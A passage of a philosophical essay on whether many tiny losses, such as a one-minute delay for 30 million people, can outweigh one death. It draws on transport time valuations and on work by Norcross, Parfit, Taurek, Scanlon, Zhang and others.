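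*f* is unlikely to be above 1 for an ordinary delay. If it were, most drivers would rather lose an hour of their lives than spend an hour in a traffic jam with the radio on, and I doubt that many would.

The official prices can produce this result because they measure different things. Holz-Rau and Scheiner note that the German price of a death reflects damage to the economy, while the price of travel time reflects what people would pay. Even where both prices reflect what people would pay, as in the United States, one is for a quicker journey and the other for a slightly smaller risk of dying, and they come from different studies.

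Hauer asked why most people find the result disturbing if officials derive both prices from people's preferences. The economist Thomas Schelling had suggested that people can value a change in the probability of their own death, even though nobody can value the death itself. Hauer did not think this helped, because people who have no meaningful preference about being dead won't gain one when death becomes remote and improbable. He suggested that a ballot or a jury might decide such questions more legitimately than a calculation. Some critics of transport appraisal refuse to price safety at all. Riley (2018), in *Do small savings in travel time matter?*, quotes the view that a person's life has "an infinite value". On that view *f* is zero and no number of small delays could outweigh a death, but the same reasoning would forbid spending money on quicker journeys whenever it could be used to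 prevent deaths.

The official figures are therefore best read as a rough range. They make an *f* of about a half to three-quarters defensible for a delayed driver, and the break-even for 30 million people falls inside that range. Someone who imagines the delay directly, as with the novel on the train, could reasonably put *f* at a third or less.

### Whether one minute is a loss at all

All of this assumes that a minute is worth a sixtieth of an hour. Transport economists have argued about that assumption for decades, because a new road often saves many drivers only a minute or two each.

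Some people would value small time savings less per minute than large ones, for two main reasons. Travellers may not notice a change of less than about five minutes, a threshold that Holz-Rau and Scheiner take from earlier surveys. They also can't always use the time they save. Someone who reaches a shop at 8:58 instead of 8:59 still has to wait until it opens at nine. Surveys seem to support this view. Several studies, including *Values of Travel Time Savings in the UK* (Mackie, Wardman and colleagues, 2003), found that travellers put a lower price per minute on small savings than on large ones.

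The main objection to discounting small time savings is that the value of a road would then depend on how it was divided into projects. Suppose a government widens a road in five stages, each of which saves two minutes, and its analysts count savings of under five minutes at half value. The stages are worth five minutes if assessed separately but ten if assessed together, although drivers end up with the same road. Allsop (2011) makes this objection in the title of *Discounting small time savings will favour big schemes*. Discounting small delays would instead understate harm. An agency that counted one-minute delays as nothing could impose sixty of them, one at a time, without recording any loss.

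The threshold argument is a reply to the claim that people can't use a minute. Suppose that trains leave every ten minutes and that 30 million people, heading for the station at random times, are each held up for a minute. Nine in ten will catch the same train and just spend a minute less waiting on the platform. The other one in ten will miss it and wait ten minutes for the next. Three million people lose ten minutes each, which comes to 30 million minutes, the same total as if everyone had lost one. A one-minute delay therefore makes most people no later and a few people ten minutes later, for an average loss of one minute.

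This works only if people are spread evenly over the possible arrival times. If most of them leave home early to be safe, fewer than one in ten will miss the train, and the delay will cost less than the sum suggests. (They have paid for their safety margin in advance, by getting up earlier.)

It also causes a problem for our example, in which the lost minute has no further effects. If a minute matters only because losing it sometimes makes people miss a train, then *f* is zero here, because nobody misses one. The 30 million lose something only if the minute itself is worse than the one they would have had. It seems slightly worse for someone who spends it bored in a queue, but it may be no worse for someone who spends it staring at their phone and would have done so anyway. The prices in the table include the cost of missed trains and late arrivals, so they probably overstate *f* for a delay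 of this kind.

The value of a lost minute also depends on whether the delay is permanent. Commuters whose journey becomes a minute longer for good can set their alarms earlier or shorten breakfast, so they lose a minute of sleep or breakfast every day. Someone answering a survey may imagine tomorrow's journey, with the rest of the day already planned, and see no use for a minute. This is a reason to distrust low survey values when deciding whether to build a road that will last for decades. But the 30 million lose their minute once and without warning, so the low values may be about right for them.

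Britain and Germany value small time savings differently. The UK Department for Transport asks analysts to report savings in three bands (up to two minutes, two to five, and more than five) but to value every minute at the same rate, because it sees no evidence for doing otherwise. An international review for the Department found that Germany used lower values for small savings, according to *Treatment of time savings varies between countries experts find* in TransportXtra. In 2021, Andy Obermeyer, a transport economist at TU Dresden, set out the arguments on each side and the conditions under which a government can treat small savings separately. If USDOT valued a one-minute delay at half the usual rate, its break-even with one death would double to 75 million people.

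A different objection applies to time savings of any size. The transport researcher David Metz pointed out that average travel time had not changed in more than 30 years. Allsop reports this but disputes how much it matters. When roads get faster, people seem to travel further instead of spending less time travelling. But they presumably do so because they want to get somewhere, and Holz-Rau and Scheiner accept that one could count the longer trips as a benefit. The objection also depends on people adapting over years, which they don't do in response to a single lost minute.

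### Which minutes are being added

In Parfit's version of the question, each person gets an extra minute of life. This avoids the difference between waiting and dying, so *f* might seem to be 1 by definition. Chappell argues in *Aggregating the Right Moments* (2017) that people tend to picture this case wrongly. Asked to choose between one extra year for one person and one extra minute for each of a million people, they imagine the minute on a deathbed, where it is likely to be worth far less than an average minute. If it were worth a tenth as much, the million minutes would equal about 69 days of ordinary life, and the single year would be worth more.

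Chappell suggests imagining that whatever eventually kills each person begins a minute later. The extra minute then falls in the middle of a life, where it might let someone finish a piece of work or go on enjoying an afternoon. It will make little difference to most people, but among a million it will make a large difference to a few. In this version of the case, Chappell finds that the intuition against adding up the minutes "disappears entirely".

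The years that the dying person loses need the same care, because about a third of them would have been spent asleep. Sleep rates 0 on the scale used earlier, and the delayed people are awake. If only waking minutes count, the dying person loses 14 million, and the break-even *f* for 30 million people, as a share of a waking minute, falls from 0.70 to 0.47.

A reader of Chappell's post objected that the trick works for minutes but fails for smaller amounts. A thousandth of a cent for each of a billion people adds up to $10,000, but nobody can use a thousandth of a cent. Chappell replied that this is because bank balances don't come in thousandths of a cent, so nobody is just short of the next whole cent. If they did, one person in a thousand would gain a usable cent, for the same total. An extra minute on a deathbed is like a fraction of a cent added to an empty account, since there is nothing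 for it to complete. The reader doubted that time works like a finely divided bank balance. People do not plan or feel anything to the nearest picosecond, so an extra one might never make a difference to anybody.

Chappell has the stronger argument in this exchange when the loss is a minute, because people do sometimes finish things with a minute to spare. That advantage is less clear for the amounts that the formula allows. Forty years divided among everyone now alive comes to about 0.15 seconds each, and a full aggregator who counts that as equal to a death is right only if some of those people are better off for having the extra time.

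## The case for adding up small losses

Full aggregation sounds least plausible when someone asks how many headaches, or lost minutes, it would take to outweigh a death. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross avoids that direct comparison by moving from death to headaches through a series of harms, each a little less serious than the one before, and comparing each harm only with the next.

### From headaches up to a death

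Someone might think that a death is worse than any number of minor headaches because they believe that anything worse than a headache is worse than any number of headaches. Norcross calls this belief "wildly implausible". A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but it is surely worse for billions of people to have headaches than for one person to sprain an ankle. By the same reasoning, enough sprains outweigh a broken ankle, and so on up to some kind of mutilation, enough cases of which outweigh a death.

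Starting from the death, the steps are:

1. One death is less bad than some large number of mutilations.
2. Those mutilations are less bad than a larger number of slightly lesser injuries.
3. The series goes on in this way down to broken ankles, which are less bad than a still larger number of mild sprains.
4. Those sprains are less bad than a vast number of mild headaches.

"Better than" seems to be transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. We can therefore join the steps and conclude that the single death is less bad than the headaches.

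Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, Lives and Value*, rejects the conclusion that enough headaches can outweigh a life, but calls it "difficult to deny". Schönherr (2017), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, lists the four premises Dorsey identified in the argument. They are that headaches are bad, that bad things can be added up across people, that any bad thing can be outweighed by enough of some lesser bad thing, and that "worse than" is transitive. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of these premises or show that they don't lead to it.

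### The same steps with delays

The argument also works with lost time. In the table, a lost year is a year that an otherwise healthy person spends waiting, for example in a quarantine ward.

| People affected | What each of them loses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their life, with 40 years left | 40 years |
| 100 | A year | 100 years |
| 2,000 | A month | 167 years |
| 100,000 | A day | 274 years |
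| 4 million | An hour | 456 years |
| 400 million | A minute | 760 years |

Each row seems worse than the one above it. For example, if they had to choose, most people would probably say it is worse for 40 people to wait an hour each than for one person to wait a day. The step from the death to the lost years also depends on *f*, which measures how bad waiting is compared with being dead. A hundred years of waiting outweigh the 40 years lost to the death as long as *f* is above 0.4. The later steps compare waiting with waiting, so they don't depend on *f*, but someone who thinks that a single minute is no loss at all will reject the last step.

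Someone who doubts a step can ask for a smaller drop in each person's loss and a larger increase in the total. Suppose every step halves the loss and triples the number of people, so the total grows by half each time. After 24 steps, each person loses about a minute and a quarter, but there are 282 billion people, more than thirty times the world's population. Larger increases make each step easier to accept but the final number of people harder to reach. The 30 million people in our example together lose only 43 percent more time than the person who dies, so if we reached them in five steps, each step could increase the total by only about 7 percent. Norcross's argument is a reason to think that some number of lost minutes outweighs a death, but it doesn't show whether 30 million is enough.

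### A harm that no number of lesser harms outweighs

The most direct reply is that one of the steps is false. On this view, some harm in the series is so bad that a single case of it is worse than any number of cases of the next harm. Philosophers call this lexical superiority, after the way dictionaries order words, where later letters count only if the earlier ones are the same.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, trace the idea back at least to Francis Hutcheson in the eighteenth century. W. D. Ross thought it likely that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. Parfit claimed that a hundred years of ecstasy would be better than an eternal life in which the only good things were muzak and potatoes, even though every day of it would be worth living. Knutsson (2016), who finds the same idea plausible for harms, lists several philosophers who have held that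 torture, pain or premature death is worse than any amount of mild discomfort.

Putting such a break at death, the obvious place for it, would mean that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Norcross doubts that anyone who thinks about this seriously can believe it. Claiming that life is infinitely valuable doesn't help either. Li (2006), in *Can Many Headaches Morally Outweigh a Human Life?*, also wants to resist Norcross's conclusion, but points out that if a finite life had infinite value, at least some of its minutes would too, and we could lose an infinite amount by standing in a queue.

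Dorsey puts the break lower on the scale of harms, between those that wreck a person's life projects and those that don't. A life project is a major plan that someone sincerely endorses and that shapes much of their life, such as becoming a philosopher or a trombone player. On this view, a death is worse than any number of minor headaches because it ends such projects and they don't. The same would apply to lost minutes, so a rescuer who followed Dorsey would save the person with 40 years left, however large the crowd.

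Dorsey's view has an advantage over putting the break at death because it doesn't imply that any extension of life, however short, is worth more than any improvement to it. The philosopher James Griffin thought it implausible that a few extra moments of life must be better for someone than seeing the Northern Lights.

Schönherr objects that wherever Dorsey draws the line, two very similar harms will fall on opposite sides of it. Suppose that Bob's life project is to play the trombone, and Ann must press one of two buttons. The red one will give Bob terrible headaches whenever he hears a trombone, so he will take up the flute, his second choice, instead. The green one will give everyone on Earth headaches almost bad enough to interfere with their main plans. Ann should clearly press the red button, even though it is the only one that would make someone lose a life project.

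Dorsey could reply that a harm counts as serious only if it stops someone from having any life project. Schönherr then changes the case so that the red button gives Bob migraines that leave him unable to do anything worthwhile, and the green one makes everyone on Earth give up all but one of their projects. It still seems that Ann should press the red button.

The delays lead to the same difficulty. Perhaps a month in quarantine would make a swimmer lose her place at the Olympics, while she could recover from three weeks. If the line between serious and minor delays falls there, then delaying this one swimmer for a month is worse than delaying all of humanity for three weeks. That is hard to believe, and drawing the line elsewhere would lead to a conclusion just as hard to believe.

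Justin Klocksiem draws the boundary between discomfort and pain. As Knutsson describes his view, a hangnail or a mosquito bite causes mere discomfort, a skinned knee or a broken bone causes real pain, and any amount of discomfort is better than a long enough episode of pain. A boring minute on a platform would presumably count as discomfort at most. This boundary is more plausible than one at death because the harms near it are mild, and people do seem to feel a difference between being uncomfortable and being in pain. But it still implies that the mildest pain, if it lasts long enough, is worse than any amount of the worst discomfort.

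### When each further harm counts for less

Someone can also accept every comparison of one harm with many lesser ones and still reject Norcross's conclusion. After its first step, the argument has to show that many harms, not just one, are outweighed. If a hundred sprains are worse than one broken ankle, for example, it assumes that a million sprains are worse than ten thousand broken ankles. That follows only if the badness of one person's injury does not depend on how many other people are injured.

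Erik Carlson, a philosopher who replied to Norcross in 2000, objected that the main argument relies on a false assumption. Knutsson reports that Carlson appeals to diminishing marginal value: each further case of a harm adds less badness than the one before, and the total approaches a limit that it never passes. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Millian Superiorities*, work through an example with goods, and the same numbers work for harms. Say that the badness of a death is 5, that of a mutilation 3 and that of a headache 2, and that each further case of the same harm adds half as much as the last. (The numbers are unrealistic but easy to add.)

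| Harm | One case | Three cases | The most that any number of cases can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Mutilation | 3 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Headache | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |

Three mutilations are worse than one death, and three headaches are worse than one mutilation. But no number of headaches is as bad as a death, because their combined badness never exceeds 4. "Worse than" is still transitive here. The series fails at the second step, which requires some number of headaches to be worse than three mutilations, not just one. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* makes the same point about harms in general. Enough of each harm can be worse than one instance of the next more severe harm, even if no amount of the mildest harm is worse than the most severe one.

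So Norcross's argument is not logically valid without a further premise, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call independence. Independence means, roughly, that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse.

Rejecting independence has a serious drawback when the harms fall on different people. If the total badness of headaches has a limit, the billionth headache adds almost nothing to the total, although it hurts the billionth person as much as the first headache hurt the first person. With the halving rule, the first ten people to lose a minute would account for 99.9 percent of all the badness that lost minutes could ever have, and the losses of the other 29,999,990 would hardly count. A gentler rule would spread the badness over more people, but as long as the limit is lower than the badness of a death, later delays must eventually count for almost nothing.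 A person in the crowd could fairly object that their minute shouldn't matter less because strangers are waiting too.

The view that no number of lost minutes is as bad as a death has a second unwelcome consequence, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove. Suppose we go through a series of ever shorter delays, and 20 minutes is the last one that could equal or outweigh a death if enough people suffered it. Suppose also that a billion people would be enough. Since no number of 19-minute delays is as bad as a death, a billion 20-minute delays are worse than any number of 19-minute delays. Every such series contains a pair like this, however small the steps.

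Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could not agree on whether this is acceptable, and left the question to their readers. According to Knutsson, Arrhenius finds it implausible, while Rabinowicz is not worried by it. The proof also assumes that we can rank any two outcomes. Without that assumption, we get only the weaker result that no number of the 19-minute delays is worse than the billion longer ones. Some people would like to say that enough cases of one harm outweigh any number of a lesser harm, but that a single case doesn't. The discussion note *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* shows that they must then reject even a weakened version of independence.

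Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, points out another gap in the argument: a series can keep falling forever without reaching the bottom. If the first delay lasts 60 minutes and each later one halves the excess over 30 minutes, the next delays last 45, 37.5 and 33.75 minutes, and none is ever as short as 30. Dorsey's third premise, that every harm has a lesser one that can outweigh it in large enough numbers, therefore doesn't guarantee that the series gets from deaths to headaches. Broome had already made this objection to Dorsey in *No Argument against the Continuity of Value* (2010), and finds the same mistake in work by Parfit and the American philosopher Larry Temkin.

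Schönherr accepts the objection but thinks a definite list easily avoids it. The list runs from a death through migraines on seven days a week, then six, then five, to a single barely noticeable headache. The table of delays is also a definite list, with only five steps. Such a list doesn't prove that each step is true, but a critic has to say which one is false.

### Giving up transitivity

Temkin keeps the steps and rejects transitivity, using an example from the philosopher Stuart Rachels. The example concerns the pains of one very long life, so it doesn't require adding across people. Temkin thinks that it is always better to have a pain than to have a slightly milder one for twice as long. After 24 swaps of this kind, two years of excruciating torture become a mild hangnail that lasts more than 32 million years. Each life in the series is worse than the one before. Yet Temkin also thinks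 that a mild hangnail of any duration is better than two years of torture, so the last life is better than the first.

Norcross doubts that anyone can judge a life of 32 million years by imagining it, but he also has an objection that doesn't depend on imagination. To explain why no amount of hangnail is as bad as the torture, Temkin suggests that two years of torture might score 7 for badness while a hangnail can never score more than 1. Norcross replies that if each life is worse than the one before, the score must rise above 7 at the first step and keep rising. So either the hangnail at the end scores more than 7, or one of the steps did not make things worse.

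Temkin can answer that an outcome has no fixed score, because how good it is depends partly on what we compare it with. He calls this the Essentially Comparative View. In *Reply to Horta*, Temkin (2014) points out that "better than" is still asymmetric on this view, so A can't be both better and worse than B.

It is harder to see how anyone could act on such a view. Norcross imagines a runaway trolley with three cars, heading for a fork with three tracks. If the driver does nothing, one car will go down each track. The driver can instead send all three cars to the left, where they will kill one person; to the middle, where they will break the legs of a million people; or to the right, where they will give ten billion people mild headaches. Suppose the driver thinks one death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the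 death.

Doing nothing is the worst choice, since it causes all three harms. But whichever button the driver presses, another would have been better, so a consequentialist driver would have no permissible option. The driver has a reason to change every choice, like the clinic that pays to swap one medicine for another until it is back where it started. A rescuer would be in the same position if they had to allow one of three harms (a death, a lost day for 100,000 people, or a lost minute for 400 million) and their views about which was worse formed a cycle.

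Another argument against transitivity uses very small changes. In Warren Quinn's example, a man wears a device that can pass an electric current through his body at 1,000 different strengths, and someone offers him $10,000 each time he turns it up by one. He can't feel any single increase, so he always accepts. At the top he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would give it all back to return to zero. Quinn concludes that the man's preferences are not transitive, although each one makes sense. Norcross replies that the man doesn't scream at all at zero and screams a great deal at 1,000, so some of the increases must make him worse off, even if he can't tell which.

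Transitivity is more plausible than any single step in the series, and Norcross notes that some people regard it as part of what "better" means. If we give it up to avoid one unwelcome conclusion, we can no longer say which option is best in many other cases.

### Vague and approximate steps

Li accepts that enough cases of one harm can outweigh a single slightly worse harm, but denies that we can chain such judgements together. Li uses "near-death" for the condition of Mary, who will become blind and deaf, lose all her limbs and suffer serious damage to her mind unless someone helps her. A hundred people in Mary's condition seem worse than one death, and Li thinks we reach this verdict by treating near-death as if it were death, so that only the numbers differ. That is a fair approximation, but the errors add up over many steps. For example, 1.001 is about the same as 1.002, which is about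 the same as 1.003, but after a thousand such steps we would be saying that 1 is about the same as 2.

Li therefore accepts adding up small losses only in some cases. In Li's view, a hundred near-deaths outweigh a death, no number of one-second itches does, and there is no definite answer for losses in between, such as 10,000 people each losing a hand. Li also uses tennis to show that comparisons with more than one dimension can go in a circle. If the better of two players is the one who wins more of their matches, then Borg may be better than Connors, Connors better than McEnroe, and McEnroe better than Borg.

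Li recognises the objection that the steps don't have to be approximate. If a hundred near-deaths are only roughly as bad as a death, we can take a thousand, which are clearly worse. Errors build up over a series of rough equalities, but not when each step is clearly worse than the one before. Li answers that severity and number don't fit on one scale, so no number of headaches outweighs a death. That may be right, but it is very close to what Li set out to prove, and the argument no longer depends on the approximations.

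Li's tax example has a similar weakness. A tyrant could take 100 units from one person, or 90 from each of two people, or 80 from each of four, and so on until 4,096 people each pay 1.25. The total rises from 100 to 5,120, but Li thinks that 4,096 affordable payments are not worse than one ruinous one. Someone who believes in full aggregation can agree, because they add up harm rather than money, and being ruined is far more than 80 times as bad as paying 1.25 units.

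Perhaps the trouble is vagueness, as in the old puzzle about a heap of sand, where removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that spectrum arguments and heap arguments differ in form, but that vagueness may often be the most natural diagnosis of both. Knutsson describes a related suggestion by the economist Mozaffar Qizilbash. A serious illness may be worse than any number of non-serious ones, but because "serious" is vague, no illness has to be worse than any number of slightly milder ones.

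This makes a break in the series easier to accept, because nobody has to say exactly where it is. But it doesn't help when the cases on both sides of the line are clear. Schönherr imagines a million people who each have serious migraines for a month, none of which comes close to ending a life project. Bob's switch to the flute does end one, but it would be absurd to call it worse than the migraines.

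A death and a vast number of headaches might instead be incomparable, meaning that neither is worse and they are not equally bad. Norcross points out that this wouldn't give people the verdict they want, which is that a rescuer must save the life. If an act is permissible only when it is at least as good as every alternative, then saving the life and relieving the headaches are both wrong. If an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, then both are permissible.

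### Taking turns

Parfit's best-known argument for adding up small benefits starts from a choice between giving one person an extra year of life and giving each of many others an extra minute. Suppose there are 1,000,001 people and we face this choice once for each of them. If we always choose the year, everyone gains one year. If we always choose the minutes, each person misses the year on their own turn but gains a minute on every other turn, for a total of a million minutes, or about 1.9 years. Always helping the person who stands to gain most would therefore leave everyone about eleven months worse off than always choosing the minutes.

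Parfit makes the same argument about pain. If each person in turn faces a year of pain, and we always spare that person instead of sparing a million others a minute each, everyone ends up with 1.9 years of pain instead of one.

The argument assumes that the choice comes up repeatedly and that everyone takes exactly one turn as the person with most at stake. If the same few people always got the years, they would gain and the rest would lose, and we would again be comparing different people's losses. Parfit also assumes that all the choices have the same moral status, so that if the whole policy is wrong, each act in it is wrong too.

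That last assumption isn't true in general. It is wrong to take fifty painkillers in fifty minutes, but that doesn't make it wrong to take one. A defender of Parfit can say that painkillers build up in the body, while the value of giving Bob a year does not depend on whether Jim got one yesterday. That is true of the years, but less clearly of the minutes. One extra minute may be worth very little to someone, but a million minutes is nearly two years, long enough to see a grandchild learn to walk and talk. The minutes may be worth more together than apart, and if so, the policy could be wrong even though a single act isn't.

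The same thing happens with delays. Imagine a country of 30 million people where everyone has an accident at 40 that kills them unless they are rescued, in which case they live to 80. Each rescue delays everyone else by a minute. If the population is steady, there are about a thousand rescues a day, so everyone spends 17 hours of every day waiting. Over 80 years this comes to 57 years of delay. Without the rescues, everyone would die at 40 but never have to wait. By simple addition, the rescues make everyone worse off if *f* is above 0.70. This is the same break-even as before, but we have reached it by adding up minutes only within each person's life. However, people who wait 17 hours a day have no time to work, see friends or sleep properly, so *f* would be far higher for them than for someone who loses a single minute once. So a verdict against the rescues in this country would not carry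 over to a single rescue that delays 30 million people by a minute.

Someone who refuses to add losses across people can still accept Parfit's verdict about the repeated choice, even where the minutes don't affect each other, because each person in that case can complain on their own behalf of losing eleven months. When the choice comes up only once, nobody in the crowd can complain of losing more than a minute. Someone who refuses to add can therefore reject the policy of always helping the one and still help the one in a single case. But what they ought to do in any one case then depends on how many similar choices will follow, and a rescuer will seldom know that.

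## The case for comparing people one at a time

The crowd in the running example loses 57 years in total, but nobody in it loses more than a minute. If the rescuer saves the life, 30 million people can each complain of losing a minute, but nobody can complain of losing 57 years. If the rescuer spares the crowd instead, one person can complain of losing 40 years, far more than anyone else could have lost. Those who refuse to add losses across people think that a rescuer should weigh only complaints that somebody could actually make.

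*Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) quotes a passage in which C. S. Lewis takes the same view of pain. If two people sitting side by side have equally intense toothaches, we can say the room contains twice as much pain, but neither person feels twice as much.

### Taurek's coin

John Taurek (1977) applied this thought even to deaths. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, he imagines owning a small supply of a life-saving drug. David needs all of it to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. Most people would give it to the five, but Taurek would flip a coin so that all six have an even chance. He would do the same with fifty people against one.

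Taurek questions the usual reason for saving the five, which is that five deaths are worse than one. He asks whom they are worse for. Each of the five would be worse off if the five died, and David would be worse off if he died, but nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as David's. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five rather than one, because he cares about objects for their value to him. But his concern for people is based on how much each person's life matters to that person, which doesn't increase when four others are also in danger.

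Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, he would do nothing wrong by taking it, even though five strangers would die. He concludes that another owner may take David's side and give him the drug. If five deaths were so much worse that everyone had a duty to prevent them, it would be odd for David to escape that duty by preferring his own life.

Flipping a coin looks absurd when a coastguard captain has to choose between the two ends of an erupting island, one crowded and the other nearly empty. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to sail to the crowded end, but thinks the duty comes from an agreement among the islanders, who share the ship. If none of them knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, a rule of saving the most people gives each of them the best chance of rescue. People who have always lived at the nearly empty end have no such reason to agree, and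 Taurek admits that the justification fails for them.

Taurek thinks a bystander need not always prevent the greater of two unequal losses. The bystander may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, since the first stranger could permissibly save his own arm. But Taurek accepts that a loss can be so much smaller than another that the person facing it ought to bear it, and that a bystander should then prevent the greater loss. A minute is surely that small compared with 40 years, so Taurek would presumably save the life in the running example without flipping a coin.

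### Parfit's reply

Parfit thinks the argument from David's own choice rests on a misunderstanding of what David may do. Most people believe they may give some priority to themselves. They think they may save their own arm, though not their own umbrella, rather than a stranger's life. It doesn't follow that a third person may save someone's arm rather than a stranger's life, because the arm would not be the third person's own. Taurek needs the permission to extend to saving anyone's arm, and Parfit could think of nobody else who believed that it does. Such a permission would also allow a bystander to relieve one stranger's minor pain and leave another in agony.

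Parfit replies to Lewis that a person might reasonably judge having fifty minor headaches to be worse than having one migraine, because they would suffer more in total. If fifty people each have one of these headaches, the total suffering is about the same. Lewis counts only what one person can feel, but Parfit asks why we shouldn't then count only what a person can feel at one time, which would make a year of pain no worse than its worst moment.

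So the 57 years are a real quantity, even though no one person loses them all. Parfit recognises that whether a rescuer should act on them is a separate question. He suggests that people who would always prevent one much greater harm rather than many small ones could say that the urgency of a claim "does not always correspond to the badness of outcomes." They could then agree that it is worse for a million people to suffer than for one, and that a rescuer should save a million people from a harm rather than one person from the same harm.

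Parfit suspects that many people who side with the one do so because that person would be worst off. To test this, he asks whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind rather than save any number of blind people from getting arthritis. Whoever goes without help will end up with both conditions, so the one would be no worse off than any of the many. If we want to help the many in this case, our concern in the earlier cases was for the worst off.

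Suppose, in the running example, that everyone in the crowd has a disease that will kill them at 30, and that the person in danger is already 40. Whatever the rescuer does, each person in the crowd will have had a worse life than the 40-year-old, so priority for the worst off would favour giving each of them the minute. Most people would surely still save the 40-year-old, so they must care about how much each person stands to lose as well as how badly off each would be.

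### Justifying a choice to each person

Few philosophers have adopted Taurek's coin toss, but many share his reluctance to add up different people's losses. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, complained that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons when they offset one person's loss against other people's gains. I might accept an hour at the dentist to avoid a week of toothache, because I get the benefit as well as the pain, but the person who dies in the running example gets none of the minutes saved.

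The philosopher Thomas Nagel took impartial concern to mean imagining oneself in each person's position separately, without merging them all into one. This leads to pairwise comparison, which weighs one person's loss against another's. Under Scanlon's version, contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A person can reject a principle only for reasons of their own, such as the burden it would place on them or how unfairly it would treat them, and not because of the combined losses of many people.

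In the running example, the person in danger would lose 40 years, or about 21 million minutes, under a principle of sparing the crowd, while nobody would lose more than one minute under a principle of saving the life. The person in danger could therefore reasonably reject the first principle, and nobody could reasonably reject the second.

This reasoning doesn't depend on *f*, the discount rate or the price of a statistical life, which together moved the break-even by tens of millions of people. A rescuer who saves the one person can also justify that choice to each member of the crowd, because someone else stood to lose far more than they did. A rescuer who spared the crowd could not offer a similar justification to the person who died. Scanlon's verdict on Jones in the transmitter room rests on the same idea.

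As Zhang points out, someone who reasons this way can even accept Norcross's conclusion that enough headaches are worse than a death and still save the life.

### Five lives against one

If we can compare people only one at a time, it is hard to say why a rescuer should save five people rather than one. Each of the six would die if not rescued, so a comparison between any two of them is a tie.

Scanlon and the American philosopher Frances Kamm try to solve the problem by letting an extra person break the tie. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, sets out their reasoning with three people. If only Alan and Bob are in danger and the rescuer can save just one, either choice is fine. If Christine is also in danger, the rescuer can save her along with Bob. Christine can complain that if the rescuer may still choose Alan, the decision is the same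 as it would have been without her. She can argue that since Alan's life was enough to balance Bob's, hers should tip the balance. She makes this complaint on her own behalf, and it doesn't seem to depend on adding her claim to Bob's.

Doggett replies that Christine makes a difference even if the rescuer may choose Alan, because a rescuer who goes to Bob must now save her as well. If a fourth person, Diane, joins Bob and Christine, she doesn't change where Kamm and Scanlon would send the rescuer, since they would already choose the larger group. Her presence only means that a rescuer who goes to that group must save her too, which is the same difference Christine makes on Taurek's view.

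The philosopher Michael Otsuka had already objected, in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* (2000), that the argument still adds claims together. Christine and Bob each have a claim equal to Alan's, so their claims outweigh his only if the rescuer considers the two together. Brooks (2002), in *Saving the Greatest Number*, reports a reply from Rahul Kumar that Bob is simply lucky to be with Christine, but agrees with Otsuka that the argument combines their claims. Luck may explain how Bob came to be in the larger group, but not why being there should entitle him to be rescued.

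Zhang has further objections to the tie-breaker. If all that Christine can demand is that her presence should matter, a weighted lottery that gives her and Bob a two-thirds chance and Alan a one-third chance would satisfy her. Her complaint would also be no stronger as one of a billion people left to die than as one of two.

### What one life is worth giving up

Zhang's own solution gives each person a different complaint. If the rescuer saves Alan and lets Bob and Christine die, the rescuer treats Alan's life as worth giving up two others for. Bob's life matters as much as Alan's, so it must also be worth giving up two lives for, and certainly one. But saving Bob would have meant giving up only one life, Alan's. Bob can therefore object on his own behalf that the rescuer has undervalued him, and his objection grows stronger the more people the rescuer lets die for Alan.

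Zhang extends this to unequal harms by requiring that what we would give up for each person be in proportion to what that person has at stake. Suppose paralysis is half as bad as death, and a rescuer saves one person from death rather than five from paralysis. The rescuer has given up the equivalent of two and a half lives to save one, so preventing one case of paralysis should be worth giving up one and a quarter. Saving the five would have meant giving up only one life, so each of them can complain. If only three people face paralysis, preventing one case should be worth giving up three-quarters of a life. Saving the three would mean giving up a whole life, so none of them can complain. If "in proportion" means a strict ratio, the rescuer should save the larger group once it has more than four people, whereas under simple adding the threshold is more than two.

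Trivial losses need separate treatment, because otherwise enough of them would also take priority over a life. With losses of a minute each, it would take about 440 trillion people, since the ratio of 21 million is squared. Zhang argues that a very minor interest stops being a reason at all when it conflicts with a life. Someone who folds up a Rembrandt to steady a wobbly table misunderstands the kind of value the painting has, not just the amount, because a steady table is no reason to ruin it. In the same way, Zhang thinks, a headache is no reason to let someone die, so people with headaches can't claim equal consideration against a life.

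This is a better answer than the tie-breaker because it explains why a rescuer wrongs each person in the larger group and why numbers matter more as they grow. But Bob's complaint still depends on two deaths being a greater loss than one. Zhang accepts this, and holds that totals can help shape people's complaints as long as the complaints belong to individuals. Muñoz (2024) points out in *Each Counts for One* that this answer won't persuade Taurek, who denies that two deaths are worse than one.

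### Equality on both sides

Parfit ended his reply to Taurek with an appeal to equality: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." (Harris's rule for hospitals uses nearly the same words.) But Taurek had thought that a policy of always saving the larger group was as incompatible with equal concern as saving people in order of their IQ.

Muñoz compares Parfit's and Taurek's principles with voting rules and argues that equality supports neither principle. Suppose a rescuer can save either Al or both Bob and Cait, and each of the three votes for their own rescue. Under majority rule, Bob and Cait win, as Parfit would want. Under unanimity rule, one option beats another only if everybody prefers it. Al can veto the rescue of the other two, and they can veto his, so the rescuer may choose either option, as Taurek thought.

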